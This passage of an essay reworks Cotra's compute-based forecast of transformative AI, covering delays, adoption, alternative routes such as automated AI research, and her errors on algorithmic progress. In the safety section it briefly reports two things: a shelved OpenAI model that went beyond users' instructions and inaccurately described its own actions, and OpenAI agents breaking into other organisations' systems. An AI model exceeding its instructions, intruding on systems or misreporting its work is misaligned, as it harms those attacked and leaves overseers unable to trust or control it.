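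The final run, testing and adoption cannot start until the inputs are available, so the time they take adds to any delay from missing inputs.

### Experiments and failed runs

Before a final training run, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Cotra estimated in 2020 that a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final run. She expected the ratio to fall to between 2 and 10, because developers would have more reason to cut the overhead as runs became more expensive.

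*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they went public. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12.3% of Z.ai's and 22.6% of MiniMax's. Total research compute therefore cost about 10, 8 and 4 times as much as the final runs, respectively. According to Epoch AI, the OpenAI estimate counts only the runs that produced released models and treats preparatory "derisking runs" as overhead.

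These ratios leave out salaries. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training a model. If the same share applies to whole projects, the ratios rise to between 7 and 16. OpenAI's ratio is probably the best guide, because a company at the frontier can't copy what has already worked elsewhere.

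When Cotra set her ceiling on spending, she assumed that a project's total budget would be five times the cost of its final training run. If the ratio is 15, the same budget buys a final run a third of the size, and on her trends effective compute takes one to two years to make up the difference. That correction belongs in the probability that the run is affordable.

Most experiments are small enough to finish before anyone can afford the final run, so they need not cause any delay. Faults that appear only at full size can. A failed run delays the project by its own length plus the time it takes to find the fault, perhaps six months to a year in total. Such faults would be a permanent obstacle only if the method never worked at the required scale, and Cotra's 10% chance that no anchor suffices already allows for that.

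### How long a very large run takes

If a training run is long only because it requires a lot of arithmetic, more chips will shorten it. A developer that can't yet buy enough chips may finish sooner by waiting. Suppose effective compute grows tenfold every two and a half years, as on Cotra's trends, and a run would take three years on the cluster available today. A developer that waits 13 months can buy a cluster 2.7 times as powerful and finish in another 13 months, about ten months earlier than if it had started at once.

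In general, developers finish soonest if they never start a run longer than 1/g years, where g is the continuous growth rate of effective compute. With g at 0.92 a year, the limit is about 13 months. It rises to about 21 months once spending reaches its ceiling and growth slows to a factor of ten every four years. The size of a run should therefore add no more than a year or two to the forecast.

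Extra chips don't help with model updates that have to happen one after another. Processing the 10¹³ data points from Cotra's formula takes 1,000 updates in batches of 10 billion, and 100,000 in batches of 100 million. Beyond a certain batch size, however, the extra examples mostly repeat information already in the batch.

| Time the model must act per data point | 1,000 updates at human speed | 100,000 updates at human speed | 100,000 updates at 1,000 times human speed |
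|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 9 hours | 37 days | 53 minutes |
| 9 hours | 1 year | 103 years | 38 days |
| 1 year | 1,000 years | 100,000 years | 100 years |

These are minimum times, assuming the developer has enough chips to process each whole batch at once. The times in the last column also require a simulated environment that runs 1,000 times faster than real time.

For short horizons, the sequence of updates adds almost no delay. For medium horizons, it could add anything from a month to a century, depending on batch size and whether the work can be done in simulation. For year-long horizons, it is close to a permanent obstacle unless developers find feedback that arrives sooner. This obstacle hardly affects a forecast for 2036, but it matters more towards the end of the century, when the long-horizon anchor contributes more to the affordability probability.

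### Reliability and safety

METR's time horizons describe tasks that a model completes half the time, which is far too unreliable for a firm that wants to replace its staff. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast essay recorded in July for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin cites METR's rule of thumb for such tasks: models complete about a third of them every time, a third some of the time and a third never. Repeated attempts help only with the tasks that models complete some of the time.

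Wiblin thinks high reliability requires several more doublings of the time horizon, which was doubling every four months. Three to six doublings at that pace would take one to two years. It could take longer if progress slows around 2030, when he expects the AI industry to use so much of the world's chip production that it can no longer grow by diverting chips from phones and other products.

A transformative model probably has to be reliable. Some uses can tolerate mistakes. A trading firm, for example, can limit how much money its AI controls. But it's hard to see how such uses alone could have an effect as large as the Industrial Revolution's.

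Safety problems delayed releases for fairly short periods in 2026. TechSpot reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of GPT-6 Astra because of the model's "critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI released it on 3 September with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that only businesses had access at first.

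Later that month OpenAI cancelled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) says it had planned to release in October. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that tests had found the model could go beyond a user's instructions and inaccurately describe what it had done. In November the company released a later model, which it announced in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Users therefore waited about a month longer than planned for a new model.

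A forecaster shouldn't add these hold-ups together, because a developer can train its next model while the current one waits for approval. A late release therefore delays TAI only if it affects the transformative model itself or slows the work leading to it. A pause in training is more serious. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face and other organisations, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company hadn't said when its largest reinforcement learning run would resume.

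Judging by 2026, it is reasonable to add several months to the forecast for safety work, or a year or two if the problems get harder as models become more capable. Safety concerns would block TAI permanently only if every developer insisted on assurances that nobody could ever provide. An unsafe model can also be transformative. Cotra told Filan that her colleagues chose the definition of TAI to cover AI whose effects might be "intensely good or intensely bad".

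### Regulation, public opposition and funding

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Even if this interruption delayed TAI by the full 19 days, it would lower the probability for a year in the 2030s by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

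A ban could have a much larger effect. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) reports that one of Casar's priorities for the next Congress is now a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. By early December, neither proposal had become law.

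Political pressure may slow developers even without legislation. TechSpot points out that OpenAI announced it was slowing development just over a week after Sanders threatened Senate action against companies that didn't. But the attack on Hugging Face had given OpenAI another reason to slow down, so the threat may not have been decisive.

The delay from a temporary ban on TAI depends on when the ban applies. A ban that ended before the compute was affordable might cause little delay, since chips would keep getting cheaper for other uses. If only one country had a ban, developers elsewhere could continue. To stop TAI permanently, governments would have to agree on a ban and enforce it against ever smaller projects. With the price of compute halving every two and a half years, a run that costs $100 billion today would cost about $6 billion in ten years and $400 million in twenty, even without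 better algorithms.

An international agreement to pause AI development is possible. OpenAI has promised to advocate common international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. But a pause of several years, or even a decade, seems much more likely than a permanent one.

Local opposition has mostly affected data centres. Cunningham and colleagues cite figures from The Economist showing that opponents stopped at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026, and that developers cancelled $85 billion worth of projects over three years. Epoch AI puts current investment at nearly $1 trillion a year, so the cancelled projects equal about a month's investment. These cancellations reduce the supply of compute, so a forecaster should count them in the affordability probability.

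A collapse in funding is a more plausible cause of a long stall. Wiblin estimates that the data centres the industry is building in 2026 must eventually bring in about $600 billion a year to give investors a good return. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* and The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Other companies earn money from the same data centres, but the gap is still large.

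The AI winters that began in the 1970s and 1980s each lasted roughly six years or more. A new one would probably cause a delay of similar length, but the readiness estimate should include only the part of that delay that a lower spending curve doesn't already cover.

### From a capable model to faster growth

The definition of TAI matters more here than for any other adjustment, because a capable model alone doesn't meet Cotra's growth definition. Doubling the world economy in two and a half years takes growth of roughly 32% a year.

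In 2026, AI's abilities far exceeded its economic effect. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On GDPval, an OpenAI test of well-specified computer tasks from 44 professions, Wiblin reports that graders preferred a human expert's answer to that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 less than 5% of the time, although the graders were themselves AI systems. Yet the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that output per hour in the third quarter was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier.

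Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

Part of this gap exists because the models still lack abilities that most jobs require, not because adoption is slow. On AA-Briefcase, a test that simulates a month of office work, Fable met every requirement of a task only about 3% of the time. The adjustment for training environments already covers these missing abilities, so the allowance for adoption should start from a model that can do the jobs.

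AI adoption may be slow because firms have to reorganise before they get much out of a new technology. American factories took around 40 years to achieve large productivity gains from electricity, partly because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods. Professional licences, liability rules and staff resistance could slow AI in a similar way. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI might get better very quickly at tasks with easily checked answers, including improving its own algorithms, but still do little for output elsewhere.

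Tasks that AI can't do would also hold back growth. Suppose AI does 80% of the economy's work at negligible cost, the remaining 20% is indispensable, and everyone moves into it. Output can then rise fivefold at most. If that takes 25 years, growth from this source averages 6.6% a year, well short of Cotra's threshold. If it takes five years, growth averages 38% and exceeds it. Whether the same technology counts as TAI could therefore depend only on how quickly firms adopt it.

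**The case for fast adoption.** A transformative model could do much of the work needed to adopt it. Factory owners had to work out how to use electric motors, but a virtual worker could study a firm's procedures, rewrite its software and train its staff. Andon Labs, which tests AI in real businesses, has put an AI manager called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona hired two baristas, arranged electricity and broadband, and applied to the police for permission to put tables outside. But it made up the floor plan in that application, and the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. Current AI can do some of the practical work of adoption, but not well enough to work unsupervised.

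Demand has also grown extremely fast. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times its level a year earlier. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue for the quarter, annualized, was $108 billion, or roughly a third of a percent of US GDP. If that tripled every year, which Cunningham and colleagues give as the usual rate for AI companies, it would reach about a tenth of GDP in three years. Revenue isn't the same as added output, and OpenAI's growth has recently stalled, but these figures show how a technology can spread rapidly for years before it appears in national statistics.

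Another limit is the number of chips available to run the model. On Cotra's assumptions, the short-horizon requirement falls to about 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2036. A cluster that can complete this training run in 100 days can then run about three million copies of the model at human speed. Working around the clock, these copies would do the work of 12 million full-time employees. Matching the US workforce of about 160 million would take 13 times as many chips. World AI computing capacity has recently been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate enough chips would be available in just over two years. At the slower growth that Cotra assumed for spending and prices, it would take about four years. Other companies' clusters and more efficient models would shorten the wait.

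Cotra's description of a transformative model supports a short lag. She told Filan that if somebody dropped such a model into the world as it was then, the economy would double "within a couple of years". A forecaster who adopts her compute requirement is therefore assuming a model powerful enough to overcome most of the usual obstacles to adoption. Adding 40 years because electricity took that long would contradict that assumption. Someone who expects adoption to take decades should instead conclude that TAI requires a more capable model, and raise the compute requirement.

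An allowance of two to five years seems reasonable for a model that fits Cotra's description. For a model that can do most office work but little else, adoption might take decades, and growth might never reach her threshold.

### Two values for readiness

A forecaster who wants to know when the model will exist might allow one year for the final run and its tests. One who uses the growth definition might add three years for adoption, making four. Both might give a 10% chance of a further ten-year stall and a 5% chance of permanent failure. If data and environments cause no delay, Cotra's affordability curve gives roughly these values:

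| What has to happen | Normal delay | Ready by 2036 | Ready by 2052 | Ready by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A transformative model exists | 1 year | 77% | 88% | 94% |
| The world economy grows about ten times faster | 4 years | 50% | 78% | 92% |

The choice of definition changes readiness by 27 percentage points in 2036 but by only 2 in 2100, when the remaining difference comes mostly from the chance of permanent failure.

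If data and environments also take three years longer than compute, the normal delay under the growth definition becomes seven years. Readiness then falls to about 33% for 2036 and 65% for 2052. A cheaper route to the same abilities would also need time to change the economy, so a forecaster who adds an adoption lag to the big-model route has to include one in the other-pathway probability too.

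## Adjust upward for other pathways

Missing data, environments and engineering lower the forecast. The other-pathway probability, o, raises it, because TAI could arrive before anyone can afford to train a single broadly human-like model, or while developers still lack the inputs for one. TAI could come from many specialised systems, from one model with very uneven abilities, from a way of learning that needs far less compute, or from AI that takes over AI research. Developers can also use compute to run a model instead of training it, which could help with any of these pathways.

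### Many specialised systems

In Cotra's formula, training compute grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.8, so a model with a tenth of the parameters takes about 63 times less compute. A shorter horizon saves even more. With the compute needed to train one brain-sized model on nine-hour tasks, developers could train about a thousand models of the same size on 32-second tasks. Different firms could pay for different models, so no firm would need the budget for one enormous run.

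Karnofsky expected a feedback loop to drive this route. Useful narrow systems attract money and attention, and their everyday use produces training data and shows firms what is blocking further automation. The probability of this route should therefore rise steadily as firms adopt AI.

The feedback between revenue, investment and better AI has appeared since then, but it has mostly benefited general models. The leading labs adapt a few large models to many jobs instead of training a separate one for each, probably because a model that has already learned from a huge amount of text needs less training for each new job. A probability of a few percent by 2036 seems enough for this route. The probability should be higher later in the century, especially if general models have stalled.

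### A model with uneven abilities

A developer can save compute by concentrating on short, automatically scored tasks, such as those in mathematics and programming, and leaving the rest to people. Current models already fit this pattern. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A November follow-up, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined where its agents still perform unevenly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026), the agents completed only 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

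An uneven model may have little effect if people remain the bottleneck. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a formula for this limit in AI research. If AI can do a share α of the work, then even with unlimited compute for running it, research output can rise by at most

Maximum gain = (1 / (1 − α))^(1/(1 − σ))

σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. At Tadepalli's central value of 0.61, automating half the work raises output at most sixfold, and automating 90% raises it at most 370-fold. If tasks can't make up for one another at all, σ is zero and the limits fall to twofold and tenfold. The probability of this route may therefore rise slowly for years and then quickly as developers automate the last tasks.

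An uneven model belongs in o only if F still describes Cotra's virtual worker. Otherwise the lower compute requirement already accounts for it.

### A method that needs much less compute

Cotra estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP by age 32. Developers already use more than that to train large models. If researchers found a way of learning as efficient as the brain's, compute would no longer be the obstacle. Karnofsky suggested that neuroscience might inspire such a breakthrough, but in 2021 he saw no particular reason to expect one within 15 years.

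There is little sign so far that models can learn unfamiliar skills from as little experience as people need. Cotra wrote in 2022 that she had seen hardly any evidence of this, and language models still train on far more text than a person could read in a lifetime.

A forecaster with no roadmap to a breakthrough might assume a constant yearly chance of one. At 1% a year from the end of 2026, the probability of a breakthrough is about 10% by 2036, 23% by 2052 and 52% by 2100. The yearly chance could fall as researchers use up the easy ideas, or rise as AI does more of the research.

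Most new methods shouldn't raise o, because the compute forecast already includes algorithmic progress. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, explained this with the game of Go. A computer could in principle play by searching every possible sequence of moves, but that would take far more compute than exists in the world. Every practical Go program is a more efficient way of doing something that was already possible in principle. Likewise, a new way of building AI is algorithmic progress.

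This argument covers a new method only up to the rate of progress already built into the forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects a new method to cut the compute requirement 100-fold by 2036 and other improvements to cut it another tenfold, for a total of 1,000-fold. If the requirement in the forecast already halves every three years from 2020, the forecast includes a 40-fold reduction by 2036, and only the remaining factor of 25 is new.

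On Cotra's trends, effective compute grows 25-fold in about three and a half years. The affordability probability for 2036 therefore rises from 18% to about 25%, the value it would otherwise reach in 2039 or 2040. Multiplying the full 100-fold gain by the existing 40-fold reduction would give 4,000-fold and a probability of 28%. Once F includes the extra factor of 25, it fully accounts for the method, so o should stay the same.

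A method should raise o only if it doesn't depend on one large training run, for example because researchers design most of the program directly.

### AI that automates AI research

In 2020 Cotra pictured a transformative model as one that could do almost any remote job, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work in machine-learning research and engineering would be enough. If people would need ten years to work out how to train an AI scientist, AI that made the field ten times faster could shorten that to one year.

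This route needs less compute because the model has to master only one field. Cotra expected that the model could be smaller and learn mostly from short tasks, since programmers leave much of their reasoning in their code. It also wouldn't need to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does. She accounted for all this by lowering her compute requirement, so anyone who uses her 2022 requirement has already counted much of this route in F.

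Anthropic estimates that Claude, its AI model, led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). People still supervised the work, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The company introduced this measure in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, along with measures of how well people oversee its AI agents and how it allocates compute.

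Claude has also improved at deciding what to do next, which is much harder to check than programming. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

METR, which measures time horizons, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that AI's help explained much of the difference. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*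 (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Doubling the pace of algorithmic progress is important, but the gain belongs in F because it isn't a separate route to TAI. If algorithms halve the compute requirement every year and a half instead of every three years, the requirement after ten years is a tenth of what it would have been. On Cotra's trends, that brings affordable compute forward by about two and a half years. The other-pathway probability should cover the possibility that automated research keeps accelerating until it no longer depends on the forecast's trends.

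Tadepalli examines the conditions under which automated research would keep accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. AI has to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, or people become the bottleneck. The compute needed to run AI also has to fall quickly enough, because otherwise developers spread the same chips over more tasks without getting much more work done.

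The first condition requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double the maximum research output in the formula above. The second requires it to more than double the automated work that a chip can do. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 doublings for the first and 1.07 for the second, so the cost of running AI is the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations that vary the inputs across published estimates. Tadepalli warns against treating this share as the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because the data are too noisy to support a precise figure and come from past rather than current AI development. The share depends most on how fast AI becomes more efficient. It is 0% in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest.

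The estimate of 3.45 may also be too high. It relies on METR's time horizons and assumes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At the recent rate of one doubling every 131 days, the human share of AI research would have fallen by about 70% between February and August 2026. Anthropic's figures imply that the share led by people fell by only about a quarter, from over 99% to 74%. At that slower rate, Tadepalli's calculation gives about 0.8 doublings, too few to sustain the acceleration. But AI may be able to do work that people still choose to lead, and six months of data from one company is weak evidence.

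Critics of Cotra's 2022 argument also argued that many record results had come from fairly simple methods and enormous amounts of compute, so vastly more researchers might spend most of their time waiting for experiments. OpenAI likewise expects that its overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in its researchers' code and experiments. Tadepalli's model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments.

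The probability of this route should rise steeply over the next several years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to design its own successor without people has not been achieved and is not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. If AI still can't automate AI research by 2040, despite far more compute, there is probably a serious obstacle, and each further year should add less to the probability.

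*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's security and technology research centre CSET, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance. Most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to release.

### Spending compute on running the model

A developer can let a smaller model reason for longer, make several attempts or check its own answers instead of training a larger one. Together with reinforcement learning, these methods produced much of the progress in 2025, and a forecaster who tracks only the size of the initial training run will miss most of it. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes a similar gap in pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the initial run. This measure leaves out what the model later learns through reinforcement learning, including how to solve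 science problems and write code.

The cluster in the adoption estimate could train a model with 2.5 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days and then run three million copies at human speed. With a cluster a hundredth of the size, a developer could train a model with a tenth of the parameters and run 300,000 copies of it. If each copy had to do 100 times as much reasoning to match the larger model, the smaller cluster could support only 3,000 copies at human speed, which would do the work of about 12,000 full-time employees.

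That is a very large research laboratory but adds very little to the world's workforce, so extra reasoning helps most with automating AI research. The compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance is also falling. Tadepalli cites an estimate that it falls about 3.2-fold a year for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. At that rate, a 100-fold penalty would disappear in four years, though the estimate comes from a small set of models over a short period.

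Nobody knows how far reasoning can replace training, especially on tasks where a model can't identify which of its attempts is right. If extra reasoning lets a single smaller model become transformative, the training requirement should fall and o should stay the same.

### Yudkowsky's objection

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), Yudkowsky argued that these alternatives make the date of affordable compute almost irrelevant. He imagines a series of conversations with people who used biology to forecast AI, including the roboticist Hans Moravec. In 1988 Moravec estimated that the brain performs ten trillion operations per second and predicted human-level AI for about 2010, when he expected a supercomputer to match that speed.

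In Yudkowsky's view, the hardware needed for AGI depends on how much researchers know about building it. Knowledge only increases, so the requirement falls every year while the supply of hardware grows, and AGI becomes possible when the two meet. To predict that date, a forecaster would need to know how quickly knowledge will grow and how much hardware each level of knowledge requires, but nobody can determine either. Biology provides only one data point, the amount of computation evolution needed, and evolution's methods were very unlike an engineer's.

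He therefore didn't expect anyone to train a brain-sized model on ten trillion examples. He thought that if AGI came in 2040, researchers would have used a method that nobody yet knew. A slow brute-force method might be possible in principle, but he expected someone to find a better one before it succeeded.

Karnofsky agreed that TAI probably wouldn't come from brute force. His reply was that Cotra's estimate could still set limits on the date. He contrasted it with a climate model, which tries to include every major influence on temperature in order to predict a particular value. Cotra left out influences that would certainly matter, so her model couldn't pinpoint a year. But it could show which probabilities would be hard to defend:

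| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found defensible |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

He reasoned that by 2060 developers could afford some of the largest training runs anyone might need, and would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. By 2100 they could afford as much computation as all animals in history had performed. Deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly a decade, so he also thought Yudkowsky was too confident that a new paradigm would take over by 2040.

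If cheaper routes are as likely as Yudkowsky believed, o is high and TAI comes before the compute for the big model is affordable. This is compatible with treating the date when that compute becomes affordable as an upper bound. Yudkowsky's more damaging point was that what we don't know could also make AI more expensive. If the big-model route needs more compute than Cotra's anchors allow, or doesn't work at all, that date is not an upper bound. Progress with scaled-up neural networks since 2021 makes this less likely.

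Yudkowsky was right that an upper bound gives little information about how much earlier TAI might come. He gave few dates, but Astral Codex Ten reports that he once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. A forecaster can't judge whether that was a good bet from an upper bound of 2052.

### When affordable compute is an upper bound

The date when compute becomes affordable is an upper bound on the date of TAI only if the data, environments and engineering are always ready by then. In that case, the chance of TAI by a given year is at least F. Otherwise, we can only be sure it is at least F·d, the chance that the big-model route has succeeded by that year.

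If the other inputs can cause delay but not permanent failure, the bound moves later. A three-year delay moves the median on Cotra's curve from 2052 to 2055. If there is also a 10% chance of permanent failure, the big-model route reaches 50% only when the compute has been affordable for three years in about 56% of futures, which happens around 2060. The probability from this route alone never rises above about 70% this century (90% of 78%).

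These results are close to Karnofsky's probabilities for 2060 and 2100, though he reached his by lowering his estimates to meet a burden of proof. The results also show why he was right to call the bound soft. If a missing input can permanently stop the big-model route, TAI isn't guaranteed by any date unless another route is certain to succeed.

### A value for 2036

Evidence about automated AI research makes the 3% used earlier for o in 2036 look too low. The Redwood Research essay on easily checked tasks put the probability that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. Suppose there is an even chance that the acceleration then sustains itself, and a two-thirds chance that the resulting AI learns other jobs and spreads through the economy by 2036. Multiplying these gives about 10%, and adding the original 3% for all other routes brings o to about 13%.

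With F at 18% and d at 70%, the probability of TAI by 2036 rises from 15% to 24%. This reverses Cotra's near-term adjustment, because other routes add more than missing inputs take away. If d is 33%, as it is under the growth definition with a seven-year delay, the two effects cancel and the probability is again 18%.

Replacing the 30% with the 15% that the same author had estimated earlier lowers o from 13% to about 8% and the probability of TAI from 24% to 20%. o should also be conditional on the big-model route having failed, but the 30% isn't. If chips are too expensive for that route, or a ban has stopped it, automated research is less likely to succeed too, so 13% may be somewhat high. On the other hand, the calculation ignores any chance that AI research becomes fully automated between 2029 and 2036.

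For later years, a forecaster might raise the probability for automated research to 20% by 2052 and for all other routes to 10%. If these are independent, o is 28%. With F at 50% and d at 88%, the probability of TAI by 2052 is about 60%, ten points above the probability that the compute is affordable.

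## Check the result against the record since 2020

Transformative AI had not arrived by December 2026. That is weak evidence against Cotra's forecast, because her raw curve gave only an 8% chance of affordable compute even by 2030. Her inputs are easier to check, since developers have spent more than five years buying chips, training models and improving algorithms. We can use these inputs to test F, the affordability probability, but we can learn little from them about d and o.

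### Close on compute, far off on algorithms

Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, according to Hadshar. At her projected price for compute, that would buy about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The table compares these figures with those for GPT-4.5, a very large model OpenAI released in 2025. GPT-4.5's cost is an Epoch AI estimate that John Crox cited in reply to a reader of *Takeoff speeds update crunch time*, his 2025 update of a later forecasting model. Its compute figure comes from *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors*, a critical essay from 2026.

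| Input for 2025 | Cotra's 2020 forecast | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the run | $1 billion | About $400 million |
| Compute in the run | 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | More than 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020 | About 3-fold | About 240-fold |
| Effective compute, in 2020 terms | About 10²⁷ FLOP | More than 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP |

Cotra overestimated spending and underestimated how much compute a dollar would buy. In 2022 she raised her figure for FLOP per dollar in 2020 almost tenfold. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as her reference chip, large companies paid two to three times less than she had assumed, and developers were using about half of their chips' capacity instead of a third. The two errors had opposite effects, and her forecast of physical compute was still within an order of magnitude.

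The superforecasters whose answers Hadshar fed into Cotra's model did much worse on spending, even though they answered in 2022. They expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but developers had passed that by 2023. They also expected spending to double only every 8.4 years and compute prices to halve every 4.1 years. With these inputs, Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090. They were closer than Cotra on algorithms, with a halving time of 1.6 years, but their question covered only image recognition.

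The large error was in algorithmic progress, the input on which Cotra said she had spent the least time. Astral Codex Ten traces it mainly to a 2020 paper in which Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that this was too fast for a transformative model, because researchers can't work directly on a model that doesn't exist yet, as they can on a narrow benchmark. She therefore lengthened the halving time to between two and three and a half years. Epoch AI now estimates about eight months.

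Her caution explains the smaller part of the error. If she had used 16 months unchanged, she would have forecast a gain of about 13-fold by 2025 instead of threefold, which is still 18 times too low. Astral Codex Ten attributes the rest to AlexNet's task being easy, with most of the improvements already found. On harder tasks, closer to the limit of what AI can do, efficiency improves much faster.

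The same review seems to misstate Cotra's forecast when it says that she expected AI to improve 3.6-fold a year, while the true figure was 10.7-fold. Over five years, that would be a gap of about 230-fold, or 2.4 orders of magnitude. But a few paragraphs earlier, the review gives 3.6 as Epoch AI's figure for growth in physical compute, and multiplies it by a threefold algorithmic gain to get 10.7. Crox puts the growth in effective compute in the later forecasting model at about 2.5-fold a year, against about 12-fold in Epoch AI's data. Cotra's trends after 2025 work out at about 2.4-fold a year.

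Cotra's forecast of effective compute in 2025 was about 20-fold too low, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. Compounding her growth rate of 2.5 times a year against the observed 10.7 for five years gives a 1,400-fold gap, but this overstates her error because her slow trends start in 2025, and she expected spending to jump to $1 billion before then. The error in the growth rate matters more for later years because it compounds.

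Even the observed rate is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that agree fairly well: Epoch AI's eight months, Dario Amodei's guess of fourfold a year, and about threefold a year in a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds a gain of 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It tracks the model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and it includes improvements made after the initial training run. If the rate was 16-fold for two of the five years, effective compute in 2025 was 28 times higher than in the table.

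The usual estimates may also be too high or too low. As Crox points out, Epoch AI can't fully separate the effects of better algorithms from those of better training data. Some adjustments help one family of models but not the next, while others help more as models grow. The transformer, for example, the design behind today's language models, does better than older designs at large scale and worse at small scale, so a comparison of small models would miss the gain.

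### What the correction does to 2036

A forecaster can keep Cotra's forecasts of prices and spending and correct only her forecast of algorithmic progress. Her trends give a training run of about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2036, and she expected algorithms to be about 40 times as efficient by then as in 2020. If efficiency instead tripled every year until 2025 and then grows 2.25-fold a year, the slower rate that Crox's central scenario reaches in the early 2030s, algorithms in 2036 will be 1.8 million times as efficient as in 2020. Effective compute will then be about 7 × 10³⁵ FLOP.

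In the original forecast, effective compute reached roughly that level just after 2050. F for 2036 therefore rises from 18% to about 48%. Correcting this one input raises the forecast by 30 percentage points, while Cotra's conversion lowered it by three.

The result depends on removing her ceilings on algorithmic progress, which limited the total gain to between tenfold and 100,000-fold. At a threefold gain a year, the total would pass the lowest ceiling in about two years and the highest by 2030. If progress stopped at the highest ceiling, F for 2036 would be about 36%. Some anchors had lower ceilings, so keeping each anchor's own ceiling would reduce F further.

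Faster progress also increases the effect of missing inputs. On the corrected curve, F is about 33% in 2033 and 48% in 2036, so a three-year delay lowers it by 15 points, compared with less than six on the original curve. The readiness probability is about 70% in both cases because it depends on the proportion lost. With an other-pathway probability of 3%, the chance of TAI by 2036 is 35% on the corrected inputs. Raising that probability to 13% to allow for automated AI research gives about 42%, though the corrected growth rate may already include some of that acceleration.

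The absence of TAI so far lowers these figures slightly. By 2025, effective compute had passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10²⁸ FLOP. Cotra's distribution gave roughly a 6% chance that so little compute would be enough for TAI. Ruling out that possibility completely would lower the corrected F for 2036 from 48% to about 45%. It is too early to do so, because a developer with enough compute might still lack the data or the environments.

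### One bad number or a bad method

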